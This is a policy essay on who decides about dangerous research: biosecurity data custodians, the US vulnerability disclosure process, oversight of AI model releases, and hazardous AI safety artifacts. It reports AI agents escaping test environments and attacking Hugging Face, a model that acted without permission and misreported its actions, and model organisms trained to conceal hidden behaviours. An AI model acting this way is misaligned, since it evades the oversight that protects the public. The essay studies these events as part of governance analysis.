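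When users work with material inside a secure environment and can't take copies, the number of copies doesn't grow with the number of users, so a custodian can admit more people for the same risk. Keeping everything in one place also creates a more attractive target. Training large AI models inside such an environment would require expensive computing, and existing environments haven't had to support training at that scale. The approach hardly works for a short method in a paper, because a reader can remember it.

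### How the US government reconsiders secret software flaws

The IBBIS scheme allows the material to be opened when the risks subside, but Microsoft's account gives no date for checking whether they have. Without a date, a restriction can last simply because nobody has a reason to question it.

The US government has a procedure for this problem in computer security. When an agency finds a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can either tell the maker, so that the flaw can be fixed, or keep it secret and use it for spying or police work. Agencies decide which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

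The charter's default is to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. The agency that found the flaw sends a recommendation to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies then have five business days to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree. If they disagree, their specialists try to settle the matter before it goes to an Equities Review Board. The board includes intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but also departments such as Commerce, Treasury and State, which have more reason to want flaws fixed.

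Board members look for consensus and vote if they can't reach it. An agency can contest the result, which sends the case to the National Security Council's committees. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board must reconsider it every year until somebody discloses or fixes the flaw. The secretariat writes an annual report with at least an unclassified summary.

Some evidence suggests that reviewing old cases changes some decisions. In its first public count, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had first gone through the process in an earlier year. The office didn't publish how many flaws the government had kept secret, so outsiders can't tell what share of the old cases those ten were.

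The process has gaps that a research body should not copy. Agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can limit what the agencies may disclose. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party for a way into a terrorist's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. A custodian should refuse material that comes with terms like these, because otherwise an author could use a contract to prevent a result from being reviewed.

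Secrecy also failed badly at least once. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret, reportedly for more than five years, before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, the group published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Reviewers reconsidering a restriction should therefore ask how likely the custodian is to lose the material and what defenders would need to have in place before that happens.

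### Where research differs from software flaws

A software flaw usually has an owner who can repair it. Disclosure starts the repair, and once users have installed the patch, the information is nearly harmless. There is no comparable fix for a method of making a virus more transmissible. A vaccine may take years to develop, and it can't be distributed over the internet like a patch. The government's default of disclosing software flaws makes sense partly because secrecy leaves the public exposed, but disclosing a dangerous method may create the exposure.

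Disclosure also differs between the two cases. An agency can tell one company privately and wait for the fix before anyone else hears about it, but a researcher with a paper on a flu virus has no single company to tell.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process offers no model for an author's appeal, because agencies are deciding what to do with their own secrets and nobody outside the government has a paper waiting to be published or a right to publish it. Its disputes are between agencies, and the NSA, which often benefits from secrecy, runs the secretariat.

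The protein-design study is unusual because it resembles a software case in most of these respects. The hazard was a gap in screening software that the makers could patch. The risk should therefore decline as more companies install the patches, which gives reviewers something to measure. Wittmann and colleagues found that two of the four patched tools performed well in the harder test and that upgraded versions of the other two improved. This favours opening access to some of the older material, but they also warn that better design tools could defeat this whole method of screening.

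Not every DNA company has to screen its orders. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, called on US lawmakers to make screening mandatory, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The IBBIS committee could set a condition for opening a tier, such as independent evidence that nearly all commercial orders pass through patched software, and check every year that it is still met.

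Some security researchers, such as Google's Project Zero, use a stricter deadline. Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not the company has finished. The deadline works because it puts pressure on the company, which can remove the danger. A dangerous biological method has no equivalent party to pressure, and if the review body missed a meeting, the method could be released irreversibly. The body should instead have to reconsider each restriction by a fixed date and publish a list of overdue cases. A short delay that gives a particular company time to install a patch can safely expire automatically.

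Reconsidering a restriction matters more as it ages. If other teams have a 20% chance each year of finding and publishing the same result, there is a 67% chance that one of them will do so within five years. Once one does, the custodian is spending money to keep honest researchers from something attackers can read elsewhere. The reviewers can check for this with little effort by searching the literature before each meeting.

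Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing has large benefits during an outbreak. This is reasonable, but the data will still be public when the outbreak ends, so reviewers should decide at the start which parts outbreak researchers need.

### Objecting to a decision

An author who thinks a restriction is too strict, or an applicant who is refused access, needs someone to appeal to other than the committee that made the decision. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent body to hear appeals, and cite the tribunals that already review decisions by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the health department. They note that decisions by NIH's data-access committees are difficult or impossible to appeal.

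The 2026 policy describes no way for researchers to appeal an unfavourable recommendation, though it requires a review of the policy itself at least every four years. Microsoft's account of the IBBIS scheme doesn't mention an appeal either. Since that scheme is a private arrangement, a rejected applicant may have no legal right to appeal.

The material has to stay restricted during an appeal, because releasing it would make the appeal pointless. Delay therefore favours the side that wants secrecy, and an appeal without a deadline is little use to a doctoral student with two years of funding left. The people hearing the appeal must also be able to read the hazardous material. Otherwise they can only check whether the committee followed its own procedure. Two or three experts, appointed in advance and with no part in the first decision, could do this without greatly increasing the number of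 people who see the material.

An applicant who is refused access needs to know why in order to appeal. The custodian can usually explain the refusal without revealing anything dangerous. For example, the project may not require the software tier, or the applicant's computers may not be secure enough. If the reason is classified intelligence about the applicant, a member of the appeal panel with clearance should at least see it.

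Someone should also be able to object that a scheme is too loose. Authors and applicants both want access, so neither will complain about a careless approval. An auditor could do this by reading a sample of approvals each year.

### Access for researchers in poorer countries

Security rules that look neutral can exclude poorer laboratories. A university in Los Angeles can add the cost of 110 security controls to a grant, but a public health laboratory in a country where H5N1 circulates in poultry may have no such grant. The strictest controls that Bloomfield and colleagues propose include specialised hardware, and software that needs months of data on how each user types. They also suggest flagging logins from unexpected countries, which would catch some thieves but also scientists who travel or work abroad.

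Vetting can have the same effect. A committee of American and European experts will recognise Stanford but may never have heard of a provincial veterinary institute. The US policy asks funding agencies to assess whether foreign institutions can provide adequate oversight before supporting risky work there. If a custodian used that test to decide who gets access to data, it would turn away the countries with the weakest health systems, some of which have the most to gain from a warning.

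Excluded countries can also retaliate. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing its H5N1 samples because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford. A custodian that holds data from a country's outbreaks but denies that country's scientists access would invite the same response, which would weaken disease surveillance.

A trusted research environment could help, because the custodian handles most of the security and users need much less equipment. Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to pay to build one so that small laboratories can comply, and suggest usage fees to keep it running. Users in poorer countries would need a fee waiver. The custodian could also let several laboratories apply through a regional institute that it has already vetted, and appoint committee members who know the institutions in each region. It should publish refusals by region so that others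 can check whether these measures are working.

### Paying the custodian

A restriction on a dangerous method may need to last for decades, while most research grants last a few years. When the money runs out, the custodian has to find another funder, stop answering requests or give up the material. If it stops answering, researchers lose access even though nobody decided to refuse them. If it neglects security to save money, the material may leak.

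An endowment avoids this but needs a lot of money at the start. For example, a hypothetical scheme that costs $200,000 a year would need $5 million to run indefinitely if its investments earned 4% after inflation, compared with $600,000 for a three-year grant. Microsoft's account doesn't give the size of its endowment. A large company can afford such a sum for one paper, but most universities can't. Sharing one custodian among many projects would be cheaper than having one for each.

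An endowment also makes the custodian more independent than yearly payments from the author's employer would, since the employer can't threaten to withdraw it. It still has to cover reconsidering old restrictions, hearing appeals and auditing approvals, which are easy to cut because nobody notices at first. Before it votes to restrict, a review body should budget for these costs and name a successor custodian that has agreed in writing to take the material.

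## Who decides on dangerous AI models

An American AI company generally doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model. The same company trains the model, tests it, judges the results and earns the revenue. Some companies have set up committees to check these decisions, and outsiders can see more than they used to, but the company still holds most of the power to stop a release.

### GPT-2 and staged release

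In February 2019, OpenAI made the first widely noticed decision to withhold a language model. It announced GPT-2, which could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a version with 124 million parameters instead of the full model with 1.5 billion. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam.

It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it watched for misuse and let several outside research groups study the larger versions. When it published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

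Staging let OpenAI see what people did with a weaker model before it decided about a stronger one. The NSABB could not do this with the H5N1 papers. But OpenAI itself set the stages, collected the evidence and decided when it had enough. It also couldn't control how long the delay would be useful. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published a model the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Competent propagandists would also try to avoid detection, so a few months without known misuse is weak evidence of safety.

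### The Stanford proposal

In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and two other Stanford researchers proposed a review board for foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*. Developers' policies varied widely at the time. Meta and the research group EleutherAI released models broadly, while Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest ones. The researchers thought it was a mistake for each developer to decide alone, partly because one unsafe release could do significant harm and partly because developers were not learning from each other.

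The proposed board would have handled requests for research access one at a time. A developer would announce which models were available and which research it most wanted. A researcher would submit two or three pages explaining the project, the type of access needed and how the team would manage ethical and security risks. At least three board members, including one from the developer, would judge the proposal's scientific merit, importance and ethics statement, and could question the researcher. The chairs would recommend approval, rejection or deferral, and the developer would make the final decision.

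The board's members would come from universities, industry and civil society. Liang and colleagues thought that the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without any developers might lose touch with reality and get little done.

The proposal relied on voluntary norms. A developer could reject the board's advice, but other people would know that it had. Liang and colleagues expected norms to develop from specific decisions and thought the reviewers would sometimes change a developer's mind. The NSABB also depended on voluntary cooperation from *Science* and *Nature* in 2012, but it had a government department's backing and only two journals to persuade.

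A bigger problem was that review would start only when a developer invited proposals, so the board would never see a model that its developer kept entirely private or posted online for everyone. The board would have done more to give researchers access to closed models than to prevent a reckless release.

No such board appears to have started work. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and vetted the applicants itself. Within about a week somebody posted the weights publicly. A board might have chosen more carefully, but everyone it approved would still have received a copy. Liang and colleagues had mentioned a safer arrangement, in which the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and researchers work with them there.

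### Committees inside the company

OpenAI's internal system is unusually well documented because two state attorneys general negotiated over it. As OpenAI (2025) described it in February of that year, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to company leaders. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above this group, oversees major releases, and can delay a release until the committee's concerns are resolved.

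In 2024 The Decoder listed four members of the board committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was to chair it. The others were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. They are well placed to question managers about security or legal risk, but none is a biologist. To judge whether a model could help a novice make a virus, they have to rely on other people's expertise, usually that of the company's staff.

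The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the for-profit company that builds OpenAI's models. California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation on certain conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's safety and security committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a contract is supposed to give it the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Directors deciding such matters may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

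On paper, the committee is much more powerful than the NSABB, whose advice the journals could ignore. But it is less clearly independent. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, while the other directors also sit on the company's. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that within a year at least two directors, including Kolter, must not serve on the company's board. In September, about a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the reorganisation, reported that OpenAI had not yet named the second such director. OpenAI had instead added two directors to both boards, each of whom ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer.

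The committee seems to use its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, that it had twice formally requested delays to models. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know when or why it requested the delays, so it is hard to tell whether they concerned serious dangers or unfinished paperwork.

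The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff to help them oversee the company. Even the NSABB's charter budgets for a fifth of one employee. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Yet the nonprofit's committee is supposed to be able to overrule the company on safety.

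OpenAI's duties to the attorneys general mostly protect the committee's existence. The nonprofit must warn California before materially changing the committee's authority, and promptly provide the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. But the memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell the state when the committee blocks a release, or when it allows one despite objections.

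Those meetings have not satisfied California, which sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack during a test, before any release. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

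These are only allegations, but if they are true, even an official with subpoena power can struggle to find out what an AI company knows, and a part-time committee may do no better. Not For Private Gain says nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes from the company's test environments. The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have intervened before the attack if it had known enough.

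Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies partly on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. This gives outsiders influence over who runs the company, but the trust does not review each model.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that, in internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported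 its actions.

Neither account names the body that made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it to the company's leaders, the board committee may have insisted on it, or managers may simply have decided the model wasn't ready. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when a task gets hard, and said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on the second.

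The commercial and safety reasons for waiting overlapped here, since customers don't want a model that misreports its work either. The case therefore can't show whether OpenAI would hold back a model that worked well for customers but was dangerous to the public.

The published evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, and there is no sign that an outsider checked it before the decision. OpenAI gave its reasons but no test results, vote or dissenting view. The NSABB, by contrast, published its vote on Fouchier's paper and the arguments on both sides after its March 2012 meeting. OpenAI could at least say which body decided and whether anyone disagreed, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

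### Testing from outside

Outsiders can test a model, review the company's argument that it is safe, audit the company or forbid the release. Having one of these powers rarely gives them the others.

Outside testing is the most established form of independent review. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given outside assessors early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. It also reported working with the American and British government AI safety institutes and with private groups including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI says that it has supported such tests since GPT-4 and that the testers use their own methods. The GPT-5 tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, planning for laboratory work and offensive hacking.

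The testers get the model while the company can still change it, whereas the NSABB saw the H5N1 work only after the experiments were over. But the company decides which version the testers get and how long they have it, and it doesn't have to act on what they find.

The British institute, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra, the model before the shelved one. Mint reports that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a victim through software the victim trusts. The institute had no power to delay Astra's release, whatever it told OpenAI beforehand.

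American government testing is voluntary too. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions the NSA's testing programme under a June 2026 executive order. The NSA has the right expertise, but it also uses software flaws for spying, so it has its own interest in the flaws these models can find. OpenAI has said it supports federal testing, possibly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

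### Reviewing the company's reasoning

A test can show that a model failed to do something dangerous on one occasion. Someone still has to judge whether the results support the company's conclusion that the risk is low.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, some of the non-public material behind the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion might still be true. It is encouraging, though, that METR publicly disagreed with a company it depended on for evidence.

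METR's review came after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, so the review could only affect later decisions. Anthropic also didn't need METR's agreement to keep selling the model.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on chemical and biological risk. The public version of such a report leaves out details that might help an attacker, and these may include the evidence most important to its argument. An outside reviewer who can read the full report and ask follow-up questions can check the argument against all of its evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the dangerous details. This is the closest AI equivalent to the NSABB's review of the full H5N1 manuscripts.

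Outside review isn't yet routine. Anthropic made its risk determination for Claude Mythos 5.1 without disclosing any outside assessment of the non-public evidence on those risks. A company that chooses when to invite reviewers can skip review when its evidence is thin. It would be better for the company to commit in advance to outside review of every model above a certain capability level.

### Auditing the company

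An auditor examines how the company works rather than a single model or report. This includes checking whether the company follows its own rules, protects its model weights and tells its board about accidents. To do this, the auditor has to be able to choose what to examine.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

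OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on November 16, the day California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of the four groups:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.
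- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

Depending on the project, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained versions of models. This access is earlier and deeper than most outside testers get, and it should help with dangers that appear before release, as they did in July.

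Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessment team and choose which of its staff they speak to. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It must approve in advance every model and document Transluce sees and every researcher Transluce talks to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

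OpenAI can shape its assessors' view of the risk by choosing whom they interview. Osterholm made a similar complaint about the speakers at the 2012 meeting, though NIH at least let outsiders with no connection to the research take the vote.

Time is another constraint. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI, and Mother Jones reports that they had only six days on site. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo will have four months.

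Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments falls short of Altman's pledge, but he welcomes it because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. That seems fair, and some limits on access are also reasonable, since each additional person with access to a model's weights might leak them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Their value will depend on whether an assessor can report that OpenAI refused a request. A list of what each assessor asked for and did not get would let outsiders judge how much the published findings cover.

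California's SB 813 would have made private oversight more formal. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers that met safety standards. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers some protection against lawsuits over harm their models caused. Developers might look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would need to check the certifiers' work and remove bad ones. The bill does not appear to have become law.

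Some federal legislators have proposed a stricter approach, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. They would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supported mandatory annual audits. But a mandatory audit only produces a report unless the law also sets consequences for companies that fail.

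### Forbidding a release

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to act against a model. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce serious risks. Where necessary, it can require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

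Developers don't need a licence from the Commission to release a model, so the Commission will often act after the release. Its orders apply only to the European market. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, which could include some that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. There is no public sign that the Commission has removed a model from the market, so it is unclear how quickly it could do so or how much evidence it would want.

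California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for breaking it, but does not let the state veto releases. Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework OpenAI wrote to comply with this law and the EU's rules promises less than its older one. The older framework provides for working with third parties on evaluations, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". A law that penalises companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less, so it should also set a minimum for what they must promise.

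In its lawsuit, California asks a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. A judge could impose binding conditions, but only after a long case about harm that has already happened. A licensing law would let the government act earlier, but Congress would probably have to pass it, and it would have to survive a free-speech challenge.

| Reviewer | When it acts | What it sees | Who chooses the reviewers | Can it stop a release? |
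|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSABB, 2011–2012 | After the experiments, before publication | Full manuscripts and briefings | The health secretary | No |
| OpenAI's board committee | Before major releases | Mostly what managers report | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Yes |
| Government institutes | Usually before release | The model, by agreement with the company | The government | No |
| METR on Anthropic's report | After release | The report and some non-public material | Anthropic invited METR | No |
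| OpenAI's embedded assessors | During training and testing | Material and staff that OpenAI agrees to | OpenAI, which often approves each person | No |
| European Commission | Mostly after release | Whatever it can legally demand | The EU | Yes, within the EU |

The OpenAI board committee that can stop a release gets most of its information from the managers it oversees, while the assessors with the best access can only publish their findings. Even without a new law, these embedded assessors could report directly to the committee before each major release, and the committee could be required to answer them in writing.

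### When the weights are open

Several of these arrangements depend on someone being able to correct a mistake. That is no longer possible once a model's weights are public, so the review of an open-weight model has to be finished before the upload. A recall order from the Commission would remove the official download but not existing copies, and an audit six months later could improve only the next release.

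A review of an open-weight model has to cover more than a review of a closed one, because anyone can retrain the model after release. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as a well-resourced attacker would, and tested the result. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" threshold for either risk.

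Repeating that training would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method instead. According to the gpt-oss model card, the reviewers received a draft of the paper and non-public details of the training data and tests, and had a one-hour session with its authors. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

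This review had the best timing of the outside reviews described here, because the experts saw non-public evidence before an irreversible decision. They also changed some of the analysis. But OpenAI chose the experts, and it released the weights without adopting three urgent recommendations. Those recommendations may have been impractical or unimportant, but an independent body would have made OpenAI explain before the release why it hadn't adopted them, and could have asked for a delay if the explanation was poor. The reviewers also couldn't rerun the experiment to confirm the central result, so they had to trust that OpenAI had tried hard enough to make its own model dangerous.

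A developer can get some of the benefit of staging by hosting a model for several months before publishing the weights. It can then see what people try to do with the model and fix weaknesses that testers missed. The trial is imperfect because the hosted version has safeguards that users of the weights can remove, and people planning serious harm may wait for a copy that nobody can monitor. The trial would still give reviewers more evidence than laboratory tests alone.

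OpenAI could afford the adversarial training and already had a committee to review the results. A university group or small company that wants to publish weights may have neither. Most of their models will be too weak to need this kind of review, but a small group can retrain a powerful open model on hazardous biological data and post the result the same day. A shared review body could provide the computers and expertise to test these groups' models before release, at a price they could afford. Without such a body, whether a dangerous model is tested before release will depend on its developer's wealth, and released weights cannot be recalled.

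## Who decides on hazardous products of AI safety research

Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave so that they have an example of a danger to study. Deciding whether to publish the result can be as hard as it was for the H5N1 papers, but AI has no established equivalent of the NSABB. The team that made the model usually decides what to release.

### What safety researchers make

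A model organism of misalignment is an AI model that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous flaw. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 of them from the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty.

At first the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a system that hides its aims competently. The team therefore trained them not to confess, then had an AI agent try to work out what was wrong with each one. Using ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised that to 58%, but it helped much less with the models that concealed best. Auditors therefore need practice on models that conceal well. A malicious developer might want the same models, and would probably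 want the training method more.

Some datasets are hazardous because of what they do to a model. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models, trained on medical, financial or sports data. On 168 questions outside the training subject, between 27% and 35% of their answers met the study's criterion for misalignment. The training text in this kind of work is typically bad advice about health or money, which a filter for alarming words would probably miss, so somebody could slip it into another developer's training data.

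To test defences, safety teams also collect attacks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards. A collection that works on a commercial model is dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness. One that works on an open-weight model remains dangerous because nobody can fix every copy.

A finding can be hazardous even if no artifact is released with it. If a team reports that a particular public model can help a novice with dangerous work, attackers learn which model to download, but defenders also learn that the model is dangerous and may have no other way of finding out.

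### What teams have released and withheld

Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, released nearly everything other researchers would need to build on their work, including the 56 models, versions built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, the training data, the auditing agent and the software pipeline that produced the models. They explained that earlier work had provided only a handful of flawed models, too few to support general conclusions about auditing.

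Other research shows how useful this sharing can be. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms, 13 of them from three other teams. One of those 13 had learned to prefer cats from training on sequences of numbers. It was the only open model of its type that reliably showed the preference its makers had trained into it, so the study would have had no usable example of that type if they had kept it private.

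The risk from the AuditBench models themselves looks modest. Anyone could already download the model they came from, and several of the behaviours are mild. The models also play a fictional assistant, and the team tested them with an instruction to stay in that role, so the behaviours may be weaker without that instruction. The pipeline deserves more thought, because a user could replace the planted behaviour with a more harmful one.

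Other teams withhold their models. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a study of how to make AI agents' rare failures easier to forecast, came with code, settings and task generators, but without the trained add-ons that alter the models or a collection of optimised attack strings. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also came without its fine-tuned models. Its authors said they had used the models for evaluation and had not released them "as deployable assets".

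Both papers include a standard conference checklist, on which authors state their safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Both teams answered "not applicable". *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* adds that its training made models of at most 8 billion parameters less likely to leak passwords and gave them no new capabilities. This is a good reason to think the add-ons are fairly safe, but it doesn't explain why the team didn't release them. Safety may have had little to do with it, since preparing files for other people to use takes work.

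The checklist's guidance defines "not applicable" to mean that the paper poses no such risks. A team that withholds something hazardous can therefore give the same answer as a team that never made anything hazardous, and neither answer mentions anyone outside the team. The question covers only data and models that a team releases, so authors don't have to explain what they withheld, tell other researchers how to apply for access, or consider whether the method they describe is itself dangerous.

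These cases are too few to show what most teams do, but they show that practice varies. One team can publish deceptive models and the means to make more, while another withholds add-ons that make models safer. BioSecBench-Refusal claims that restricted access is accepted practice in biosecurity, but AI safety has no comparable custom for models.

### Earlier proposals for review

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposed local committees modelled on the biosafety committees that review recombinant DNA research. Each would have at least seven members, including experts in AI and one person from outside the institution. A federal committee would review the riskiest projects. Before starting work, researchers would give reviewers a plan for disseminating their results and a declaration about dual use.

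Jordan sorted AI systems into four risk groups by how much they could interfere with human decisions and welfare and whether anyone could correct the damage. The lowest group includes algorithms that adjust a video game to its player, and the highest includes superintelligent systems that copy themselves beyond human control. A small model with a secret loyalty is hard to place on this scale because it does little harm in a laboratory, and the main danger is that someone will copy the technique.

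Jordan also listed ways existing review boards had failed. Some had rigid procedures that wasted researchers' time, or members chosen to reach a particular result. Others had too little money or no proper appeals process, which led frustrated researchers to evade them.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, recommended in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) that conferences and journals assess a paper's quality separately from whether it is safe to publish. A multidisciplinary group would look for ways to publish flagged papers that were otherwise good enough to accept, for example by redacting part of the method or giving the code only to vetted people.

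It warned reviewers not to rely only on the risks that authors disclosed, because authors would learn to hide them. It also suggested that the AI field explore an advisory body like the NSABB before a disaster forced the field to act, though it said the NSABB's reversal on H5N1 left that board's effectiveness unclear.

Conferences have been more willing to ask authors questions than to make decisions about hazards. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required a broader impact statement in 2020 and introduced a checklist in 2021. Ethics reviewers can examine papers that raise concerns, but like journal editors, they may see the work only after its authors have posted the paper and model online.

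*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, like the one for software flaws. IAPS wants Congress to appoint a coordinator within the US government. Developers and independent researchers would report worrying capabilities to the coordinator, and the law would require some of them to do so. The coordinator would pass important reports to agencies that could prepare a defence.

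If there were a coordinator for disclosure, a researcher who found that a public model was unexpectedly good at hacking could tell the coordinator before publishing. This could give defenders a head start, although someone would still have to decide when to publish. The coordinator should preferably be an agency with no use for the capability itself. This approach suits findings about models already in use better than it suits model organisms, because model organisms have no customers to protect.

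### Navaie's procedure

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University (2026), sets out the most detailed procedure for deciding what a safety team may withhold. It proposes a code of eight principles. The first is openness, under which teams would publish their code, data and models unless they could document a good reason not to.

Navaie is mainly concerned that safety claims go unchecked. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its central claim. If any team could withhold its evidence by calling it hazardous, teams might use this exception to disguise "selective opacity". Navaie therefore requires a committee to approve each restriction.

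The committee has at least three members: the principal investigator, a safety reviewer who is not involved in the study, and an outside expert in the relevant field. At companies and research institutes, the internal safety team can replace the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary.

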